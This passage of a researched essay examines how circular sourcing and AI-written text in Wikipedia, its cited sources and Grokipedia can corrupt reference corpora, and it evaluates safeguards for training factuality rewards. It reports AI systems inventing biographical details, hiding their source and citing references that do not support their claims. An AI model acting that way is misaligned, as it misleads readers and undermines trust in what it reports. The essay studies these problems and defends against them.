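Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives the classic image of this mistake, a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Wittgenstein was writing about people who try to check one memory against another that depends on it, but the image applies equally well to an editor who checks a claim against three copied news stories.

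Some factuality rewards could also reinforce errors spread by circular sourcing. CorVer rewards pairs of names that often occur together in Wikipedia, regardless of who wrote the passages. A similar reward based on Chinese Wikipedia in 2021 could have treated a pair of names from Zhemao's inventions as well established if she had repeated the pair often enough. A verifier that searched the web for "Brazilian aardvark" in 2010 would have found hundreds of pages, nearly all of which probably went back to one teenager.

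### Older cases and a medical one

On the day Munroe's strip appeared, The Daily Cartoonist's *Wikipedia and the Will of God* (2011) objected that history, and writing in general, share this weakness with Wikipedia. Many writers consider a question settled once they have found a citation, and the internet has only made citations easier to find.

Printed reference works contained invented entries long before AI training. *Appletons' Cyclopaedia of American Biography*, published in New York between 1887 and 1889, included biographies of people who never existed, among them explorers and naturalists with imaginary travels and publications. In 1919 the botanist John Hendley Barnhart exposed 14 fictitious botanists in it, and later researchers found many more invented people. The publisher paid contributors by length, which gave them a reason to invent entries, but nobody has proved who wrote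 the false ones.

The false botanists remained for three decades in a work that libraries kept on their reference shelves. Other works could copy the errors, but the printed volume itself couldn't gain new citations to support them. Wikipedia editors can correct an article within minutes, but they can add a citation that falsely supports an error just as quickly.

Circular sourcing can also happen without a reference work. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied how a doubtful claim became accepted in medicine through citations between research papers. The claim concerned inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

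Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 242 papers with statements on the matter. He recorded the 675 citations these papers made in support of their statements, and a colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers. He then counted the citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones.

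Four of the ten most authoritative papers in the network had experimental data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

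Greenberg identified several ways in which the literature had drifted away from the data:

- Citation bias. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental data, and the six critical papers shared the other 6%. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the four, so authors were probably avoiding the unwelcome results, not the people who had produced them.
- Amplification. Papers with no data of their own multiplied the apparent support. Four review articles by one research group carried 95% of all the citation paths.
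- Diversion. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid or its parent protein in three of its five patients. Over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.
- Invention. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come first.

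Amplification, in which citation paths multiply without new evidence, is the closest match to the copied newspapers. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite only the review, those papers add 40 citation paths to the experiments but no new experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold.

To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg altered a copy of the network so that papers supporting the claim also acknowledged the critical results. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. He also found bias or invention in eight of nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. He had asked for 27 proposals but received only these nine, which seemed to be the most relevant.

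The study examines belief in a single claim and does not test experimentally whether that claim is true. Another reader might have classified some of the citations differently. Still, the contrary results were in print the whole time, and most authors never mentioned them. Greenberg suggests that many didn't know of them because no review article mentioned them. A verifier that searched only review articles would also miss them.

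### How the known cases came to light

The documented cases prove that circular sourcing happens and show how it works, but they can't establish how common it is, because every known case is one that somebody caught. Ten known loops could be all that have ever occurred, or 1% of 1,000.

These cases are also unusual in how they were discovered. The prankster in the Guttenberg case confessed, as did Fitzgerald, who doubted that anyone would otherwise have found out. Breves's invention became public with the story of his joke. The journalist EJ Dickson had helped invent a claim that a maid in Cameroon inspired the children's book character Amelia Bedelia. The claim had been in Wikipedia since January 2009, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014), and Dickson revealed the hoax in July 2014 after noticing other writers discussing it on Twitter.

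Pranks are almost certainly overrepresented among the known cases relative to ordinary errors, which matter more for training. A prankster may confess to a newspaper years later, but whoever put 1492 in the Châtellerault table probably believed the date or typed it in the wrong place, and would have no story to tell. Wikipedia is probably overrepresented too, since its public edit history makes a loop much easier to prove there than in newspapers or textbooks.

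The longer-lived cases were about subjects few readers knew well, such as medieval Russian mines or the animals of South America. The details were harmless, so nobody had a reason to complain. Fitzgerald deliberately wrote a quotation that would not distort Jarre's life, and Jarre had died, so he could not object to it. The wording also sounded like an encyclopedia. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes a Wikipedia article on Alan MacMasters, a supposed Scottish inventor of the toaster, that lasted more than a decade and included dates of birth and death, a university education and a photograph.

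Readers can miss a contradiction when the wording is plausible. The passage on Amelia Bedelia stood for five and a half years even though it placed the maid in Cameroon and, in the next sentence, credited the author's experiences in North Africa, which does not include Cameroon.

The Guttenberg case is the exception because millions of people saw the false name. That attention spread the error within hours and led to its correction within days. Hardly anyone has a reason to check the date of a minor French dukedom, which makes it more like the coati's nickname.

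## AI-written text in encyclopedias and in the sources they cite

The pranksters and hoaxers in those cases wrote their false sentences themselves. Now anyone can have a chatbot draft a whole article in a minute, with footnotes and an encyclopedic tone. Such text gets into Wikipedia when an editor pastes it into an article or uses machine translation. Editors who write every word themselves can still cite a website that a model wrote.

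### New articles and drafts

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gave an early estimate of AI-written text in new Wikipedia articles. It used two detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or AI-written based on its wording. Each was set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024.

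Detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. If both error rates are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate here is the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches. With 5% of articles flagged and a false-positive rate of 1%, the answer depends heavily on it:

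| AI-written articles that the detector catches | True share of AI-written articles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 29% |

Brooks and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because detectors miss some AI-written text, although one of the five percentage points could be false alarms. The last row of the table is realistic for languages other than English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars, one of the two detectors Brooks and colleagues used, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, and it caught only 15.1% of the non-English AI text in their benchmark.

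IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, found AI text in about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts at the end of 2025, and in 15% to 16% in early 2026. The fall could mean that fewer people were pasting in AI text or that more were disguising it.

These percentages are for submissions, and many drafts never become articles. New articles are also a small share of the encyclopedia, which has more than 7 million articles in English alone. If new articles increased the total by 3% a year and 15% of them were AI-written, the AI-written share of all articles would grow by less than half a percentage point a year. AI-written passages that people paste into older articles would add to that.

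### Citations that do not support the text

AI-written text does not harm a reference corpus if it is accurate. The most careful check of its accuracy comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. The organisation brings in about 19% of the new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026).

Wiki Education's staff ran Pangram's detector on the 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. In the summer of 2025, about half the staff spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources. Only 7% of the articles contained the invented references that the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information, an error that is harder to notice.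 Wiki Education reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this error.

A sentence can fail such a check and still be true. Wiki Education also does not report checking unflagged articles as thoroughly. People make the same mistake, and Skarlinski and colleagues found it in about a quarter of the statements they sampled from Wikipedia's gene articles. That is still a much lower rate than in the flagged articles, where nearly every sentence failed.

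Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down" (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). A citation that doesn't support its claim can be hard for human editors to catch because the footnote looks right at a glance, and a verifier that reads only the encyclopedia never checks the footnote.

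In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits in near real time and emailing anyone whose text an AI detector flagged. It had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that autumn, based on the earlier trend, but only 5% did. By mid-2026, the detector was flagging just over 10% of the content its students added, most of it in drafts and exercises, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The organisation says it has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses, and tools that disguise such text are improving.

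### AI-written websites as references

An editor who never uses a chatbot can still bring AI text into Wikipedia by citing it. The French technology news site Next has compiled a list of about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-monitoring service, reported in November that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites.

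That is about 14 references per site. The count does not measure how many of the cited pages contain errors, or how many of the sentences citing them are false. Some sites may have published human reporting when editors cited them and switched to AI later. But each reference makes a claim appear to have outside support, and a reader who counts sources can't see that a model wrote one of them.

Next and Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, are working to remove these references and block new ones. In December 2026, volunteers are removing references to 31 sites in 31 days. At the average of 14 references per site, that would be about 430 of the 30,000, though the number could be higher because they may well have started with the most cited sites.

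Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, using two AI-text detectors and correcting for their errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages now contain text written by a model or human writing that a model edited, and that this share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

They ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. On the best-connected sites, such as those of the European Union and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. This matters for encyclopedias because an editor writing about a famous person can choose among well-known sources, while an editor writing about a village festival may find only a local website. The corrected estimates still contain some error, since they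 put AI text on up to 4.9% of pages in some groups in 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing it.

Newspapers matter more than small websites because Wikipedia's editors generally accept them as sources. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. An editor can therefore follow every rule about sources and still cite AI text. The figure is weak evidence about accuracy, since a reporter may have used a model only to tidy the prose.

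### Small language editions and machine translation

Programs wrote Wikipedia articles long before chatbots existed. In 2002, one called rambot turned US census data into short articles about American towns. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, describes the Serbo-Croatian, Vietnamese and Egyptian Arabic editions as having a large share of automatically generated content. A program that fills in a template usually copies facts correctly, but if it misreads one column of a database, it repeats the mistake in every article. This repetition makes the error easier for a model to learn.

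According to the same review, Wikipedia's policies required attribution to an AI only if no human oversaw the process, so an AI-written article could go unlabelled even if a person had barely looked at it.

A translation can preserve an error after the original has been corrected. Suppose someone uses a model to translate the article on the Châtellerault dukedom into a language with few editors, and the translation repeats the incorrect year 1492. If an English editor later changes the table to 1515, the translation still has 1492, and the smaller edition may have no editor who would think to check it.

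In a language with little other text online, Wikipedia can be a large part of a model's training data. Mistranslated words and wrong facts could then affect how the next model writes that language, and people would use that model for further translations. Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how much of an edition is unchecked translation and how much weight a developer gives that edition in training. The amount of unchecked translation is hard to measure because detection is poor outside English.

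In January 2026, the Chinese company Baidu launched BaiduWiki, a multilingual version of its Chinese encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. Baidu used AI tools to translate the articles into English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. An error in the original can therefore appear in six languages, and comparing the versions will not reveal it.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a plan for Grok, his AI company's language model, to rewrite all human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors. Grok would then be retrained on the result. On 27 October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and checks. If the company trained Grok on Grokipedia, the same model would write the corpus, judge the corrections and learn from what it had written. The announced plan does not establish that any Grok model has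 learned an error this way.

To create Grokipedia, Grok copied some Wikipedia articles almost word for word and rewrote others. One reporter found pages containing the stray text "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently because Grok was following an instruction not to credit its source. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that by December 2025 Grok was proposing more changes than people were. The site stopped carrying out readers' corrections around 22 March 2026 and resumed in September.

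The fact-checking site PolitiFact found an unsupported claim in a Grokipedia article copied from Wikipedia. The article, on the Canadian singer Feist, matched Wikipedia's except for an extra line stating that her father had died in May 2021. The line cited a 2017 article, which could not have reported his death.

An analysis published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 found that many Grokipedia articles closely resemble Wikipedia's, while a considerable minority diverge. Where they diverge, Grokipedia cites news outlets further to the political right. Another comparison, of heavily edited articles, found that Grokipedia's versions were much longer and had fewer references for their length. A preprint from Cornell University found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront in Grokipedia, although sources of such low credibility made up a small part of the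 total.

Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's coverage of himself in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). One article credited him with the career of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The article that was actually about him had 32 errors in 5,600 words, or one every 175 words. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up entirely. Wikipedia's article on him has no errors in 700 words, while an article of that length would have four at Grokipedia's error rate.

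Adair could recognise the errors in his own biography without relying on another reference work, though one biography is a tiny sample. He also sees merits in Grokipedia. It included details from obscure online sources and added context that Wikipedia often lacks, and he thinks it can make some articles more balanced. Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work.

Grokipedia's errors could reach people who never visit it. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then a current OpenAI model, often cited it in ChatGPT's answers. The Verge found that Google's and Microsoft's AI systems used it too, especially for obscure questions, where few other pages could contradict it. Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results fell sharply in February and has fluctuated since. Wikipedia's editors have ruled it out as a source, partly because of the risk of circular sourcing.

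A verifier that searches the web could also count a Wikipedia article and a reworded copy of it on Grokipedia as two separate sources. A rule that excludes copies by matching their wording would not catch the reworded one.

### How Wikipedia has responded

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to fight what they called "unsourced, poorly-written AI-generated content", as 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports. They began by looking for phrases typical of AI writing. Lebleu, a co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that they now also check editing histories and whether the citations support the claims, according to a Chinese-language news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). One AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different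 species.

English Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it, so removing an AI-generated article used to take longer than generating one. In August 2025 they let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that met certain criteria, as described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Typical evidence is a phrase that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". 林 notes that a high detector score is not enough, because some people write like chatbots.

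On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors then adopted a guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors could still have a model write half of an existing article. Reports about AI text continued to accumulate, and on 20 March 2026 the editors adopted a broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and an overwhelming majority supported the change (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

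The new guideline prohibits the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces its two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model can change the meaning so that the cited source no longer supports the sentence.
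- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language edition.

German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of nearly two-thirds. The ban's exceptions include machine translation, research and looking for errors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Since December 2025, an automatic filter has checked English Wikipedia edits for possible AI text, and since September 2026 another has checked for citations that seem to come from a chatbot. In the autumn of 2026, Wikipedia also began warning people who paste in text that carries hidden traces of the major chatbots. The warning may not appear if they retype the text or paste it through another program first.

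All these measures apply to what editors put into an article, but not to a newspaper story that a reporter drafted with a chatbot. The translation exception also leaves the smaller editions dependent on whoever happens to review a translation.

### What AI does well for editors

The ban covers writing articles, so editors can still use AI to look for mistakes and sources. Bayer's daily checks with ChatGPT and Semnani and colleagues' trial with experienced editors showed that AI is good at this. AI therefore helps remove old human errors, which developers will overlook if they worry only about the errors it adds.

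Students report similar benefits. In seven classes in autumn 2025, Wiki Education asked students to complete an anonymous survey whenever they used an AI tool. In 87% of the 102 responses, students called the tool helpful, for example in finding reliable sources or noticing a missing section. The students judged their own results, so the survey measures satisfaction more than accuracy. Nobody reported using AI to draft text, which the course prohibited.

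Some AI writing can meet Wikipedia's standards when people check it. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) reports a trial in which a model wrote one-line descriptions of articles and editors decided whether to use them. Editors published 2,125 of the descriptions, and the more experienced editors were better at choosing good ones. These descriptions are much easier to check than an article with 40 footnotes.

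WikiCrow, a system that writes articles about genes and was tested by Skarlinski and colleagues, is the strongest counterexample to Wiki Education's findings. Its citations failed to support its statements about half as often as Wikipedia's did. WikiCrow retrieves research papers and writes from them, whereas a student's chatbot may write a plausible sentence first and then look for something to cite. If this difference explains the results, the problem is how people use the models, and a ban on all AI drafting also keeps out some text that would be better sourced than the text it would replace.

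### How much of the loop people have observed

AI text enters Wikipedia, and AI systems repeat Wikipedia's content. Ross says that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles a target for people promoting a product or a cause. AI text also spreads within Wikipedia. Some students whose work the detector flagged had copied an AI-written passage from an existing article.

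In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a model reads its own earlier answers. Both work for Graphite, a company that tracks which sources AI systems use. They gave a model a question, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, and web pages to answer it from. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, added that article to the pages, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. The procedure varied somewhat between experiments.

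In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. One streamer named in half of its first answers appeared in all the later ones, while another popular streamer disappeared from them. The model cited its own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. When Druck and Smith added none of the model's articles, the answers stayed varied. The loss of variety resembles model collapse, but it happens through search, without new training.

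The simulations excluded factual questions with a single correct answer, so they show a loss of variety but not the spread of factual errors such as a false date. Two of the three designs also assumed that a search would return the model's own articles. This assumption is somewhat realistic, because Druck and Smith judged 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions to be at least partly AI-generated. But many of those questions were about the best products or places, which marketers often write pages to answer, and the AI-generated text came from many models.

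None of this evidence shows one false claim passing from a model into Wikipedia or its sources and back into a model's reward. Grok made up details about Adair that appeared in an AI encyclopedia, and ChatGPT has reportedly drawn on that encyclopedia in its answers, but the two cases involve different claims. Even if a chatbot repeated one of the made-up details, it would only have read it on a page. Training would entrench the error only if a verifier used that page, or a later one based on it, to reward the false answer.

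The published experiments with factuality rewards were unlikely to reveal this, because some of them used old snapshots. Ren and colleagues' snapshot and the one that Fan and colleagues used to check their models' reasoning both date from 2023 and predate most of the AI-written text that editors have since found. A developer who takes a new snapshot in December 2026 gets three more years of both corrections and AI-written additions.

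## Safeguards for training against a reference corpus

Developers can guard against corpus errors when preparing the corpus, computing the reward and testing the trained model. Most safeguards that researchers have tried in training address verifier errors or wrong answers to mathematics problems. Safeguards against false statements in an encyclopedia are mostly proposals.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
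|---|---|
| Giving no reward or penalty where sources conflict | Proposal; researchers have tested a similar treatment of "I don't know" |
| Weighting each verdict by how much it depends on the evidence | Tested in training |
| Correcting rewards for an average error rate | Tested in training |
| Replacing suspect answers in the key with the model's usual answer | Tested in training, on mathematics |
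| Detecting sources that copy one another | Tested on bookshop listings, not in training |
| Comparing the dates of claims and citations | Editors do this by hand; a proposal for training |
| Rechecking the answer key | Tested in training, on mathematics and database queries |
| Challenges to the corpus, and re-scoring after corrections | Proposal |
| Testing a model on errors that editors later corrected | Proposal |

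### Withholding the reward where sources conflict

In the snapshot with the Châtellerault error, the box gives 1492 and the text gives 1515. If a contradiction search such as CLAIRE finds both, the reward program can give every answer to a question about the year the same score. Every advantage is then 0, so the question doesn't move the policy towards either year.

The scores have to be equal across the whole group, because the algorithm compares each answer's score with the others, so a 0 for one answer is not neutral by itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to teach models to admit uncertainty. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A 0 is above the group's average when the other answers are wrong, which makes the model more likely to decline, and below it when most of the others are right, which makes the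 model less likely to decline.

They compared this with a reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer. For a version of Llama 3.1 that could read retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% across four benchmarks, but right answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%.

The experiment tested whether models admit ignorance, not how they handle conflicting sources, and the reward still depends on the answer key. If the key gives 1492 but the true date is 1515, then 1492 earns +1 and 1515 earns −1, so the true date scores worse than no answer. Zhepei Wei and colleagues also explored a variant that treats a question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of 256 answers matches the key, and then rewards only "I don't know". A model that always answered 1515 would never match the faulty key, so this reward would teach it to stop giving the right answer.

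When sources disagree about a fact, a better answer describes the dispute, for example by saying that Wikipedia's table gives 1492 and its text gives 1515. A verifier could accept such an answer if both dates appear in the sources. It would have to reject invented disputes, since otherwise the model could report a disagreement on every hard question. Nobody seems to have tested this in training. One weakness is that a single unreliable website could make a settled fact count as disputed. The method also wouldn't catch an error that all the sources share.

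### Checking whether a verdict depends on its evidence

A verifier can reach a verdict without really using the passages in front of it, perhaps because the claim sounds plausible. Xie, Zheng and colleagues designed *FARCA* to detect this. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into atomic claims and records which words express each one.
2. A verifier compares a claim with the Wikipedia passages that come with the training question. Its score, r, runs from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported).
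3. The program deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, and the verifier scores the claim again.
4. The program turns the size of the change, Δ, into a weight between 0 and 1: w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)). The 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data.
5. The claim contributes w × r to the reward. The program also adjusts the advantage of the particular words that express the claim.

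If deleting the key sentence changes the verdict, the verdict probably rested on that sentence and gets a high weight. Otherwise, something else produced the verdict and it gets a low weight. The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In one, the passages correctly give 1515 but the verifier misreads them, and in the other, the verifier correctly reads the faulty box.

| | Good evidence, misread | False evidence, read correctly |
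|---|---|---|
| Claim | The dukedom began in 1515 | The dukedom began in 1492 |
| Score with all the evidence | −0.80 | +0.90 |
| Score without the key sentence | −0.76 | −0.20 |
| Change | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| Weight | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Contribution to the reward | −0.28 | +0.89 |

The method reduces the unfair penalty for 1515 by about two-thirds but can't eliminate it, because even a change of zero leaves a weight of 0.31. The false date keeps almost its full reward because the verdict depends entirely on the false sentence. Xie and colleagues treat the Wikipedia passages as correct, and the method has no step for checking them.

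The formula may even give isolated errors more weight than repeated facts. If three sentences in the evidence give the right date, deleting one hardly changes the verdict, so each gets a low weight. A wrong date that appears in only one table cell gets a high weight because the verdict depends on it. Deleting every sentence that states the date would avoid this, but the version Xie and colleagues tested deletes only one.

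There is moderately good evidence that the method helps with verifier errors. In a pilot test with three verifiers, verdicts that changed more when the key sentence was removed were more often right. In training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.4 on four tests of factual accuracy with the full method and 24.4 when every verdict had a weight of 1. The method requires verifying each claim a second time, in addition to having GPT-4o split every answer into claims.

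### Correcting for an average error rate

Another approach accepts that the verifier makes mistakes and adjusts the rewards for them. If developers know the false-positive and false-negative rates, they can replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Over many answers, the corrected rewards then average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, provided the mistakes are random. Developers have to apply the correction after the algorithm has computed the advantages, which would otherwise cancel it. Dividing by J also magnifies random variation when J is small.

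Gupta and Joshi describe a second version of the correction that needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. In an experiment where the verifier rejected right answers because of their format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the mistakes real verifiers make, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

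Neither version can correct for an entry that is wrong every time. Suppose again that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, so that both error rates are 3% and J is 0.94. On the Châtellerault question, the correction raises the reward for 1492 from 1 to 1.03 and lowers the reward for 1515 from 0 to −0.03, so training still favours the wrong year, by a slightly larger margin.

The formula would work if it used the error rates for that one question. Both rates would then be 100% and J would be −1, so the correction would change the reward for 1492 to 0 and the reward for 1515 to 1. But a developer who knew those rates would already know that the entry was wrong. Zhu and Kang likewise object that such corrections assume random mistakes at a known rate, whereas errors in reference answers depend on the question and are hard to predict. When they trained on a model's own wrong answers, the correction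 failed even with the true error rates.

### Replacing reference answers with the model's own

Online Label Refinement, a method from Shenzhi Yang and colleagues, does work on individual questions. After a few passes through the training set, the program looks at the policy's most common answer to each question. It puts that answer in place of the reference answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising during training.
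- The same answer has also been the most common one over the training so far.

In experiments on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with active wrong labels, average accuracy was 41.9% with the method and 35.5% without it. On questions that met both conditions, the model's usual answer was right more than 90% of the time. The method added negligible computing time. When 90% of the labels were wrong, it raised accuracy only from 21.7% to 25.1%, about where the model had started.

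In their mathematical argument for the method, Shenzhi Yang and colleagues assume that training on correctly labelled problems helps the model with the mislabelled ones, and that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label.

Both assumptions are doubtful for facts. Learning when other dukedoms began barely supports 1515, so little offsets the faulty reward. If the policy starts by answering 1515 in 70% of attempts, that share falls from the first step, so the rising-share condition is not met. If the policy already usually answers 1492 because it was trained on Wikipedia, that answer confirms the key. The method could also replace a correct reference answer with a popular misconception that the model repeats more and more often.

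### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

These methods all use a single reference. A developer who consults several sources may outvote a corpus error, but only if the sources are independent, since copies add no evidence. Database researchers call choosing between conflicting sources truth discovery. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), added a way to detect copying using only the sources' contents.

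Sources that share an unusual error probably have copying behind it, as do two students who give the same strange wrong answer in an exam. A shared right answer is weaker evidence of copying, because both students may have studied. A fact usually has one true value and many possible false ones, so independent sources rarely contain the same false value.

The calculation starts with the odds that two sources are connected by copying, and multiplies them by a factor for each fact that both sources cover. Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each fact has ten possible false values, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. The model then gives these factors:

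| What the two sources state | Odds of copying multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The same true value | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 40 |
| Different values | 0.2 |

Of five sources that date the Châtellerault dukedom, a specialist history gives 1515, while an encyclopedia and three websites that copied it give 1492. A simple vote among the five would choose 1492 by four to one.

Suppose the five sources also date ten other titles whose correct dates specialists have already established. The history has all ten right. The encyclopedia and the three websites each have eight right and make the same two mistakes. If the initial odds of copying are 1 to 4, the odds of copying between the encyclopedia and any one of the websites rise to 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 40² ≈ 1,700, a probability of over 99.9%. The history and the encyclopedia agree on eight correct dates and differ on two, so their odds fall to 0.25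 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.04, a probability of about 4%.

The method then discounts the copies but doesn't ignore them, because a copier may have checked some entries. The encyclopedia gets a full vote, and the websites get 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 of a vote, since each could have copied from any of the sources before it. Together the four sources have about 1.25 votes, which is still more than the history's one.

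A later version of the method, in *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), weights each source by n × A / (1 − A), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false values. With n = 10, the history has a factor of 190 if it is 95% accurate, and the encyclopedia, at 80%, has a factor of 40. With 1.25 votes, the case for 1492 comes to 40^1.25, or about 100, so the probability of 1515 is about 64%. Without copy detection, the case for 1492 would be 40⁴, or more than 2.5 million, and the method would give the wrong year a probability of almost 100%.

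Developers don't know in advance which shared values are false, so Dong and colleagues repeat the calculation in rounds. In each round, they use their current best guesses about the facts to look for copying, then use any copying they find to improve those guesses.

One test of copy detection used the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. For 100 of the books, the correct names were taken from the covers. Simple voting among the bookshops found the right list for 71% of these 100 books. Copy detection raised this to 83%, and the best version, which also considered the bookshops' accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89%. Voting among only the ten most copied bookshops found the right list for 58%, so wide copying was not a sign of quality.

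Looking for shared mistakes works least well for detecting copies of a generally reliable source, such as Wikipedia. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method becomes ineffective in this case because there are few mistakes to share. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that shared four true values had a 79% chance of being independent, compared with 0.004% for two sources that shared four values, at least one of them false.

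One of Dong and colleagues' simulations closely resembles the encyclopedia case. A source that was wrong about only one fact, together with three others that mostly copied it, could get the false value accepted against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 exact copies could not do this when the source they copied was wrong half the time.

Copy detection can connect a reworded article with its original if the facts match, which is a clear advantage over comparing wording. But it needs many facts that both sources cover. That is realistic for databases and encyclopedias, but much less so for a newspaper that has mentioned the dukedom once. The best version took only 3.3 minutes to process the bookshops on an ordinary computer of the time, though comparing millions of websites would take far more computing. Nobody appears to have used the method to set rewards for a language model.

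### Comparing the dates of claims and citations

An article's edit history is a more direct clue because it shows when a claim was added. A supporting source published after that date may have taken the claim from Wikipedia, as happened with the coati's false nickname.

A reward program could apply this date test automatically. For each claim, it would find the first version of the article to include the claim, look up when each supporting source was published, and exclude sources published after that version unless they cite older evidence of their own. In the example with five sources, if the wrong year entered the encyclopedia in 2019 and the three websites were published later, the program would exclude all three without having to search for shared mistakes.

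The program would have to recognise a claim that editors had reworded or moved from another article, or it would date the claim too late and let copies through.

The test's main drawback is that it also rejects good new research. A historian who examined the original charter and published the result in 2024 would fail it if Wikipedia had already given the same date. For recent events, almost every detailed book was published after the Wikipedia article. A newer source should therefore be treated with suspicion and checked more closely, but not rejected automatically. The test also misses errors that began outside Wikipedia. If an editor copied 1492 from a mistaken book published in 1890, the book passes because it is older than the Wikipedia claim.

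### Keeping the corpus current

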